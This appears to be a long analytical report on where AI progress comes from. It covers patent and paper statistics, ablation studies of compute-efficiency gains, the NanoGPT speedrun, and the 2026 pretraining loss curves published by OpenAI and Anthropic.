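The number of patents can also change when inventors change employers. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarizes research that followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States for two decades. After moving permanently from a university to a company, researchers filed an average of 530% more patents a year and wrote 65% fewer papers. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, so some of the growth in AI patents probably comes from work that would once have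 appeared only in papers.

Patenting of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, is growing fast but tracks the leading models poorly. In July 2026 WIPO reported that new generative AI patent families rose from about 14,000 in 2023 to over 37,800 in 2025. More appeared in 2024 and 2025 than in the previous ten years combined. Generative AI's share of all AI patent families rose from 6.1% in 2023 to 8.7% in 2025.

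Patent offices typically publish an application about 18 months after it is filed, so most of the applications published in 2025 were probably filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024. They reflect the reaction to ChatGPT but predate most of the work that followed the first reasoning models.

The largest applicant was SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, with nearly 3,000 patent families, almost all published in 2025. This sudden rise suggests that one company's filing policy can noticeably change the totals. Six of the top ten applicants were in China, and the other three were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make two of the three strongest lines of public models, were not in the top ten.

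WIPO's figures contain one sign of changing methods. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train one neural network to produce images that a second network misclassifies as real, used to be the most common type of model in these patents. In 2025, large language models accounted for 14,100 patent families and GANs for 5,200, according to WIPO's executive summary. Both are forms of deep learning, so this is a change of design and emphasis within one paradigm. They also do different jobs, and GANs may have fallen behind simply because companies became more interested in text.

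### Has AI research narrowed?

Papers are better evidence about methods than patents are, since researchers publish many new techniques before anyone patents them, if anyone ever does. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) studied AI papers on a large preprint site using a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each paper belongs to each topic. A collection of papers is diverse if it covers many topics fairly evenly and the topics are not too similar.

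One study found that the variety of AI research had stopped growing by the late 2010s, even as the field expanded rapidly. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones and had more influence on other researchers. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computation, and worked less on other methods, the social effects of AI and uses in health. The evidence is better for variety having stagnated than for it having narrowed. The success of language models may well have reduced variety since then, but the study's latest version dates from January 2022, before ChatGPT, so it doesn't cover that period.

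*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (2025), by Jurowetzki and colleagues, found that after researchers joined companies, their papers tended to be less novel and have less impact. In their inventory, Wu and colleagues say the study covered 143,000 researchers and 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021, and that the researchers' work also became less disruptive.

It is hard to tell how much of this the move caused. Companies tend to recruit people whose recent papers have been unusually successful, and their next few years would probably be less remarkable wherever they worked. Companies may also keep the best results to themselves, so that published papers give a poor picture of their researchers' work. An earlier study from the same line of work, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), raised the question of whether the researchers would have done better had they stayed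 in universities.

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, estimate that researchers' moves to top technology firms reduce the number of published AI papers by about 1,000 a year.

### Rising disruption after 2014

Average disruptiveness among 646,100 AI papers fell from 1950 to 2014, then rose sharply as deep learning took over, according to a 2024 conference paper by Tang and colleagues listed in Wu and colleagues' inventory. If AI research had simply settled into refinement, one would expect its papers to have become steadily less disruptive. The finding calls for some caution, because Wu and colleagues quote the phrase "startling upward trends" about disruption, while the abstract of *Will Affiliation Diversity Promote the Disruptiveness of Papers in Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) uses nearly the same words about the mix of institutions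 behind each paper.

Other evidence makes a rise in disruption plausible. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studied papers from major AI conferences and also found a dramatic increase in disruption after 2010. *Using the Disruptive Index to Benchmark Innovation in AI Research*, a project by two University of Hong Kong students, Lau and Lau, found that disruption scores at four leading conferences fell in 2021 and rose in 2023 and 2024. But the papers from 2023 and 2024 had had very little time to collect citations.

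A different 2024 study, also with a first author named Tang, measured how disruptive papers were from their content instead of their citations. It covered 665,000 papers published up to 2023 and found that newer papers tended to be less disruptive. *Knowledge Combination Analysis Reveals That Artificial Intelligence Research Is More Like "Normal Science"* examined which works were cited together in nearly 300,000 AI publications and concluded that most of the research was incremental.

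A single change of paradigm can explain both the rise in the citation index and the lack of growing variety. If a field has five competing methods, each with its own literature, and a sixth beats them all, new papers will cite recent work on the sixth and stop citing the older literature. Disruption scores then rise, while the field goes from five methods to one. Deep learning did something like this in image recognition, speech and translation. Disruption scores should fall once researchers are all refining the new method.

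### Universities and companies compared

The evidence is mixed on whether universities make the breakthroughs and companies refine them. Liang and colleagues found that company papers had an average disruption index 42% higher than that of academic papers. In 2022, company teams produced 25 leading models and academic teams produced two. Academic papers were more novel, however, in that they drew on more unusual combinations of earlier work.

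Chow and Poon found the opposite about disruption in *Visibility Is Not Disruption*, another student project at the University of Hong Kong. They examined 399,881 AI papers from 2010 to 2021 and calculated the chance that each kind of paper would be in the top tenth for its year, after statistical adjustments.

| Authors | Chance of being in the top tenth for citations | Chance of being in the top tenth for disruption |
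|---|---|---|
| University only | 9.4% | 10.3% |
| Both | 15.4% | 7.8% |
| Company only | 19.3% | 7.8% |

The two studies probably differ because they included different papers and summarized the scores differently. Liang and colleagues used papers from selective conferences and compared averages, which a few very disruptive company papers could raise. Chow and Poon used a much broader collection that includes obscure papers. As with patents, a paper that hardly anyone cites can get a very high score by accident, and universities publish most of the obscure papers. Neither study is good evidence that one kind of institution is responsible for changes of method. Google researchers introduced the transformer, and academics produced several of the early advances in deep learning.

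### Why a field might stop looking for alternatives

Klinger and colleagues draw on an economic argument that a field can commit to one method too early. The method's initial advantage may be partly luck. Researchers had worked out many of the main ideas of deep learning by the 1980s, but the ideas became practical only when suitable hardware and data arrived. Much of that hardware came from chips designed for video games. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this a hardware lottery, because a method can succeed partly by suiting the machines that happen to exist.

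Success then attracts investment. Companies build data centers, write software and train engineers for the winning method, which makes it cheaper and better. A rival method has to compete with the winning method and everything built around it, and may lose even if it would have been better with the same investment. Economists call this lock-in. Klinger and colleagues give the example of nuclear power, where early military demand favored a reactor design that was less suitable for civilian use.

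Private incentives make the problem worse. Suppose refining the current method gives a company a 50% chance of producing something worth $20 million, all of which it keeps, for an expected return of $10 million. For the same cost, it could explore an alternative with a 2% chance of being worth $2 billion to society. The alternative is worth $40 million on average, but if competitors copy the result and the company keeps only a tenth of the value, its own expected return is $4 million. It will choose the refinement even though society would gain four times as much on average from the alternative. Similarly, in a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology even when it would be better to keep developing a second one as well.

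Large laboratories, however, are well placed to fund many uncertain projects. A company that expected to keep half the value of the alternative, because it could put the result into products used by billions of people, would expect $20 million from exploring and would choose to do so. It could also spread the risk by funding fifty large experiments, which few universities could afford. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 64%.

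Some evidence supports this reply. Google developed the transformer while it still relied on recurrent networks, and Meta has built world models. But companies' published research is less varied and less novel than that of universities, which is not what one would expect if they were pursuing a wide range of approaches. A laboratory that can afford to fund many approaches may still not do so, particularly when it is racing its competitors to release the next model. Some researchers, including David Silver, have left to pursue alternatives elsewhere.

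If lock-in means that few people have seriously tried alternatives to language models, the poor results of those alternatives so far are weak evidence that they can't work. But the number of people working on alternatives can grow even as their share of the field shrinks. If a field grows tenfold while the share working on alternatives falls from 50% to 20%, the number working on them quadruples. Klinger and colleagues' measures of variety depend on shares, so we can't tell from them whether total effort on alternatives has fallen.

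## Training experiments that trace gains to particular ideas

Patents and papers show which ideas later researchers built on, but not how much an idea improved a model. Researchers can measure that by training models with and without the idea. They usually express the result as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 10^20 operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^19, the gain is 4.

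Researchers often measure the gain from one improvement by running an ablation. They take a modern training recipe, replace a single component with its older version, and retrain the model. If the model needs 1.4 times as much computation to reach the same loss, they credit the newer component with a 1.4-fold gain in compute efficiency.

### The 2024 estimate

The best-known estimate of overall progress came from published results rather than experiments. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This amounts to about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over the whole period.

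The estimate is now mostly of historical interest. Anson Ho, its lead author, reconsidered it in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). The statistical model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which Ho says is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have biased the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. The estimate also didn't identify the inventions responsible for the progress.

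### Putting old components back

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for those inventions. They first measured how much computation it took to train a transformer of 3.6 million weights, tiny by current standards, to a loss of 5.3. This is a loose target, since a model at that level typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%.

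| Component | What it does | Change tested | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | Decides how to move each weight | Plain gradient descent to AdamW | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | After each layer's main calculation to before it | 1.87 |
| Position encoding | Tells the network where each token is | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Transforms each unit's output | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
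| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the weight adjustments during training | Three common schedules | Under 1.05 |

These gains don't simply multiply. Multiplying the separate gains for everything in the table except the optimizer gives about 3.5, but when Gundlach and colleagues reversed all four changes at once, they found a combined gain of only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because the 1.33 comes from curves fitted to many training runs, while a comparison of individual runs gives 2.7.

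They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the kind of recurrent network it displaced. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at the loose target. They then added published estimates for three other improvements: better datasets, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. This raised the total to a factor of about 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

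### A gain that grows with scale

Most of the missing factor seems to come from the size of the models. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at the loose target to 29 times at a tighter one. Changing the optimizer, by contrast, gave a nearly constant factor at every scale they tested.

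The scaling law explains the difference. A better optimizer multiplies the effective computation by a constant but leaves the exponent a, which sets how fast loss falls, unchanged. The transformer had a larger exponent than the LSTM, 0.093 compared with 0.067. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of computation gives

gain = constant × C^(1 − a_old/a_new)

Here C is the computation used by the older network. The exponent is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in C multiplies the gain by about 1.9. A hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 3.6, which is roughly the ratio of 29 to 7.9.

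Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to the scale of 2023, which they estimated at 1.3 × 10^22 operations. Because the factors multiply, the last column shows each factor's share of the logarithm of the total.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else included in the total | 2.6 | 12% |
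| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The second change corrected a mistake. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional computation on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that the amount of text should grow much faster than Kaplan's team had recommended. The mistake wasted more computation as models grew.

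The total is very uncertain. The paper's abstract gives 6,930, but changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a range of 485 to 35,860. Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, while the paper extrapolates as far as 10^23. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because few people have worked out how to train large ones well. Researchers similarly long thought plain gradient descent was a poor way to train transformers, until someone found settings that made it nearly competitive.

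Earlier evidence on whether architecture changes the exponent is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models in which transformers also had a steeper curve than LSTMs. They also cite a machine translation study that found little difference between architectures. Their conclusion that two changes account for most of the measured gain is more secure than their estimate of the total gain, because it held in all their sensitivity tests.

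A gain that grows with scale is a useful sign of a change of architecture. If an improvement gives a constant twofold gain, the old method can always match it by using twice as much compute. If the gain grows, no fixed multiple of compute is enough, because the new design gets more out of each additional operation. The transformer's gain grows with scale, unlike those of the many adjustments that followed it, which fits the earlier description of the transformer as a new dominant design within deep learning.

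A gain that grows with scale is still an imperfect sign of fundamental progress, so researchers also have to look at what changed. The gain from the Chinchilla correction grew with scale, although the correction changed only the ratio of model size to training text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) describes two later studies in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models also grew, although Gundlach and colleagues had treated it as a constant factor of 2. One study estimated a factor of 7 at 10^22 training operations, and the other estimated a factor of 20 at only 10^20. Another study found that filtering the training data helps small models but becomes less useful as computation increases.

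### Why there is no single yearly rate

Suppose a company switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018, invented nothing afterwards, and trained a larger model every year. Its methods would seem to improve each year if compared with an LSTM, but not if compared with its own 2018 transformer, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same effect with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. Efficiency grew by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but didn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, over which they assumed a constant twofold gain. A yearly rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little without a baseline and a scale.

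This matters for forecasts in which computation stops growing, for example because of a chip shortage. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as computation actually grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if computation had stayed at 10^18 operations. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers. Someone who applied the eight-month figure to a forecast with fixed computation would probably overestimate efficiency gains.

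Forethought also gives a reason why future progress could be faster than this suggests. If some ideas help only above a certain scale, today's much larger training runs may benefit from ideas whose value nobody could have recognized in 2017, and past results from smaller models provide little evidence of how many such ideas there are.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Ablations cover a few inventions that researchers chose in advance. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides a more continuous record. Contestants must train a model with about 124 million weights to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. They may change the network, the optimizer and the software. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

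In April 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, classified each record by the depth and origin of its idea. A shallow change might be a software upgrade, while a deep one is a novel idea or an unexpected application of an idea from elsewhere. The factors within each grouping multiply to roughly 31, and the shares below are again calculated from their logarithms.

| Kind of change | Speedup | Share of total |
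|---|---|---|
| **By depth** | | |
| Shallow or moderate | 21 times | 89% |
| Deep or breakthrough | 1.5 times | 11% |
| **By origin** | | |
| Imported from existing work | 6.7 times | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times | 32% |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6 times | 14% |

Imported ideas contributed so much partly because the early contestants were catching up with published research. Only one of the first 20 records, the Muon optimizer, was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models, later adopted Muon. A METR researcher assigned the labels with help from Claude, and someone else might draw the line between moderate and deep differently.

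In a July follow-up, METR (2026) also estimated that an invented change took about eight times as much work as an imported one for each 1% of speedup. It based this on the hours that a language model estimated had gone into each record, and those figures agreed only weakly with what two leading contributors remembered.

The official history credits four of the 77 records to AI agents working with people. None of the four was deep or invented, though one agent found that the program had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. METR notes that many recent human records are similar, so four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people.

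In the July study, METR tested agents directly. It started several models from the 78th record and gave each up to $10,000 for computing and model use. METR's checks confirmed gains of about 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% for GPT-5.5, but none for two older models. Each 1% gain by people had cost roughly $2,500 in labor. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the newer models' ideas but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

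Agents did better on a separate track of the contest. This track mainly allows changes to the optimizer and its settings, and it counts training steps instead of time. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990, by combining and tuning ideas that people had already published. When Prime Intellect required the agents to propose new ideas, none improved on the baseline. These tests used models now several releases old, so they are weak evidence about whether automated research will find new paradigms.

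### How far a small contest represents frontier training

The speedrun's model has well under a thousandth of the weights of the largest models. Muon came from the contest and also works at much larger scales, but many other ideas do not. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

The contest can also miss good ideas, which is harder to notice. An idea that slows down a small model can't set a record, even if it would greatly help a large one. The contest also fixes the training text, so it can't measure gains from better data. The results are good evidence of how quickly people can refine a known design at one size, but they don't help much in judging whether a better design exists for larger models.

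METR cites two analyses that compare the speedrun with OpenAI's original training of GPT-2 in 2019. Whitfill estimated a 707-fold total speedup on fixed hardware, and Gundlach estimated that cost had fallen by a factor of about 75. Both found that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. That is well below the 2.8 a year implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate, as one would expect if much of their figure came from growing scale.

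### Large ideas, ceilings and data

These results prompted a debate in 2026 about where the gains in language models come from. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that the transformer was a very large improvement, but that other changes to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than a factor of 10. Byrnes counts several other kinds of progress separately, including the ability to handle long texts, better data and reinforcement learning.

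Byrnes also separates what he calls optimizations, which fit the training program to particular chips. They take constant work, but their gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time. One commenter collected figures for large training runs between 2019 and 2025 and found that the runs used 30% to 55% of their chips' theoretical capacity, with no strong upward trend.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much-quoted guess that algorithmic progress had reached about a factor of 4 a year. Byrnes suspects that this figure includes gains that only restore lost efficiency. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its use of their capacity falls from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. If its engineers bring it back to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold gain. An outsider, who sees only more chips working at the same 60%, would count that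 gain twice by adding it to the growth in computation. Other commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current pace, which could be faster than in the past.

Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 itself cost about $43,000 in 2019. He divided the 600-fold saving into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning methods, 2.5 for optimizations and 8 for better data. These factors multiply to 600, but they are guesses, and many other divisions would fit equally well.

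The argument that data matters most comes from Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Ho finds it partly convincing because AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and because models improved in the year before his article without much growth in training computation, which would be hard to explain by a few scale-dependent inventions. Millidge saw signs in 2025, however, that algorithms were starting to contribute more, partly because reinforcement learning had begun to work well.

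In Patel and Han's experiment, described earlier, the shares credited to data and to better models depend on which is counted first. Improving data alone gave a gain of 12.0, and improving the models alone gave 3.7. Multiplying these would give 44, but improving both together gave a yearly gain of 1.57, or about 15 over the six years. If data is counted first, it contributes 12 and the models add only about 1.25, whereas if the models are counted first, they contribute 3.7 and data adds about 4.

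They also warn that better filtering may help large models less than the small ones they trained, and that much research on models makes very large training runs possible. An invention that keeps a huge run from failing may show no gain in a small one.

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predicted standard collections of text, which better training data improves only slightly. Patel and Han measured performance on easy test questions, where carefully chosen educational text can help a great deal. A few large ideas could therefore account for most of the gain in predicting text even if data accounts for much of the gain on tests.

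None of these studies measures reinforcement learning well. *AI software progress* reports that Epoch AI researchers found reasoning models to be as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. One commenter on Byrnes's article argued that data and algorithms can't be separated in reinforcement learning, because the training tasks and the training method would each be useless without the other.

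### What outsiders can't remove

Training experiments can measure how much an idea improved performance, which citation counts can't. The transformer paper's high disruption score shows that later researchers stopped citing its predecessors, but not how much better the transformer was or whether its advantage would last. Training both a transformer and an earlier design gives an estimate of that advantage and shows that it grew with scale. Experiments can also measure the gain from less dramatic changes, such as a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

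But researchers can only test methods they know about. Amodei wrote that "Every frontier AI company regularly discovers" improvements of this kind, most of them worth a factor of about 1.2, some about 2 and a few about 10. Companies keep many of them secret. Gundlach and colleagues' study also ends in 2023, and commenters pointed out that it omits several improvements published since then, including Muon.

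A discussion in the comments on Byrnes's article shows how hard it is for outsiders to identify the cause of a model's advantage. One commenter noted that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two openly documented model families from 2023 on a common-sense test while using about a tenth of the computation. Nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explained the result. Byrnes suggested that the cause was data, since Gopher's training set contained about 20 times as much text from books, but agreed that undisclosed methods might be the cause instead. Outsiders would need DeepMind's data and training recipe to find out.

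These experiments leave the largest gap in evidence for the newest and biggest models, where an idea that depends on scale would matter most. If a company had found a successor to the transformer that outperformed it only above 10^25 operations, none of these experiments would have detected it. Outsiders might see its effects in a company's results, such as the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026, but they wouldn't be able to tell which idea had caused them.

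## OpenAI's published record of pretraining loss

AI companies rarely publish the pretraining losses of their largest models, because competitors could learn from them how well the companies' methods work. OpenAI published such losses on November 22, 2026, in Pachocki's article. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, which came out in 2022. They are base models, meaning they have finished pretraining but not reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested them all on the same text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of their training.

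The table combines figures from *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, a Chinese technology publication, 2026). The last column is e^(−loss), roughly the probability the model typically gave the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
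| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

According to OpenAI, major results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

Pachocki treats loss as the measure of underlying ability because he thinks the other techniques mostly use what the predictor has learned. To predict the next line of a program well, for example, a model needs some grasp of what the program does. Loss is also a practical measure because it doesn't reach a maximum score as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before they start reinforcement learning. Pachocki proposes that companies agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor their models better.

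He also acknowledges four weaknesses listed in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to particular abilities, they miss progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

### The break in February 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's data, leaving out the unreleased model. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the speedup is about 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心. That range is about as wide as one would expect with so few models.

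Dividing the distance by different rates shows how much the estimated time depends on which rate continues. The middle row uses the average rate over the four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Yearly fall in loss | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022, before the break | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.057, four-year average | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.156, since the break | 4.6 months | 6.2 months |

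The unreleased model's loss is already nearly halfway to 0.70. The remaining drop would take about 2.5 months at the new rate and a year and a half at the old one. However, the new rate can't last long, because it would bring the loss to zero in under five years, and the lowest achievable loss is above zero.

The sevenfold figure compares a fast year with an unusually slow period. Almost all of the fall in loss before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 had a similar loss to GPT-4, despite being released almost three years later.

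A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have exaggerated the stall. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a scheme that uses them raises the loss per token even when the model predicts the text equally well. OpenAI changed its scheme between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. If the new scheme used 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be about 0.86 on the old scale. Progress before 2026 would then look faster, but the break would remain.

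### Why scaling laws predict a slowdown

Under the scaling law, each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the remaining loss above the floor, so each one lowers the loss by less than the one before. Suppose the loss is 0.90, the floor is 0.60, the exponent is 0.15, and effective computation (actual computation multiplied by any gains in efficiency) grows tenfold every year. The loss then falls by 0.088 in the first year, 0.062 in the second and 0.044 in the third. The fall can speed up only if effective computation grows by a larger factor each year or the constants in the law change.

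How much more effective computation OpenAI needed to get from GPT-4.5's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's depends on the loss floor, which is unknown. With an exponent of 0.15, it needed about 4 times as much if the floor is 0.3 and about 36 times as much if the floor is 0.6. A smaller exponent would raise both figures.

Even a factor of 36 may not be remarkable, because the two models came out 21 months apart. If efficiency improved by a factor of 4 a year, as Amodei guessed, it would improve by a factor of about 11 in that time, and OpenAI would need only about three times as much actual computation to make up the rest. On these assumptions, ordinary progress could account for the size of the fall since GPT-4.5, but it would not explain why so much of the fall came after February 2026.

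### Possible causes

One explanation for the timing is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied its accumulated research, and used computing power it could not exploit before. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, the gains were refinement, and the fast rate should fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

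Anthropic's loss record, which Kaplan published on December 4, supports this explanation. Only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company tests on its own data (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year, from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It then fell by roughly 0.025 a year, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 in autumn 2026. Anthropic's rate of decline therefore less than doubled, whereas OpenAI's rose sevenfold.

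Anthropic's unreleased models improved faster, from 0.238 in August to 0.225 in November, but this trend covers only three models over three months. If a discovery known across the industry had caused OpenAI's break, Anthropic's released models should probably show a larger break too.

More computation would also be refinement. A comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected one-gigawatt data center campuses, including OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, to be complete in 2026. But a leading model no longer needs an enormous training run. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many far fewer. OpenAI has not given a comparable figure alongside its pretraining losses.

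The effects of computation and new algorithms are hard to separate, because some algorithms help more at larger scale. A company could develop such an algorithm in 2024 and see most of the benefit in 2026, when it trains a larger model.

Better training data is another likely cause, and it is also a refinement. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) mentions deciding how much code to include as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves models. This example also raises a measurement problem, because a model trained on more code will predict OpenAI's code better even if it has not improved at anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord has criticized the graph for this reason.

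In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The three sets of losses agreed closely, so a test on code is probably not misleading in general. But agreement was sometimes weaker between individual datasets, and OpenAI's codebase is a single, rather unusual dataset. A model trained on other files from the same company would have learned its naming habits and internal tools. OpenAI also says it has only a small amount of held-out text.

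The best candidate for a change of method is the looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times before it predicts a token. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra uses this design. By the four tests applied earlier, this would at most be a new design within deep learning, since engineers could keep most of their skills and equipment. The timing also doesn't fit very well. ARC Prize published its results for GPT-6 Astra in September, about seven months after the break, so the design may have contributed to the later fall but probably didn't start it.

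Pachocki says that a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which also suggests that the largest inventions have yet to arrive. A backlog of refinements is the best explanation of the break so far, but OpenAI has not published enough to rule out other explanations.

### Data that would separate the explanations

| Possible cause | Kind of change | Useful evidence |
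|---|---|---|
| More computation | Refinement | Loss plotted against training computation |
| A backlog of research | Refinement | When OpenAI found each improvement and when it first used it |
| Better training data | Refinement | The same network trained on old and new data |
| Training data closer to the test | Neither, only a better score | Loss on unrelated text written after training |
| A new network design | Possibly a change of method | Old and new designs trained on the same data at several scales |

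Raschka asks for a graph with computation instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, more computation would be enough to explain why loss fell faster. If they lay below it and reached the same loss with less computation by a constant factor, better data or many small improvements would be the likely explanation. If that factor grew with scale, it would point to a new design, although the Chinchilla correction also made the factor grow with scale, without a new design.

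OpenAI could also give the date it finished training each model. METR's graph uses release dates, so loss seems to fall faster if a company starts releasing its models sooner after training. If OpenAI had shortened the delay between training and release by six months during the nine months after the break, progress that appears to have taken nine months would have taken fifteen, and the yearly fall in loss would be 0.094 instead of 0.156.

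### One objective, many methods

Loss measures how well a system predicts text, based on the probability it assigns to each next token. A simple program could count how often each word follows another in a large library and turn the counts into probabilities. Researchers can score that program, a recurrent network and a transformer on the same text. The objective stays the same even if engineers replace everything that produces the probabilities, just as the airspeed record continued through the change from propellers to jets.

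A collection of refinements can therefore bend the loss curve sharply, and a new method can leave it smooth. A better method could even have a higher measured loss. Text diffusion models, for example, start with a scrambled passage and improve all of it in several steps, so they train on a different objective. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan includes text diffusion among the choices that could raise a model's measured loss without harming its final performance. LeCun's preferred systems predict abstract summaries, so they might have no next-token loss to report.

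### Gains that loss leaves out

Kaplan objects to relying on loss mainly because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning. He compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that the research group Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks.

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
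| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but both reasoning models scored higher. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one.

A loss test requires a model to predict the next token of an existing text immediately, so a reasoning model can't first write out the intermediate steps that give it much of its advantage. OpenAI says that such reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

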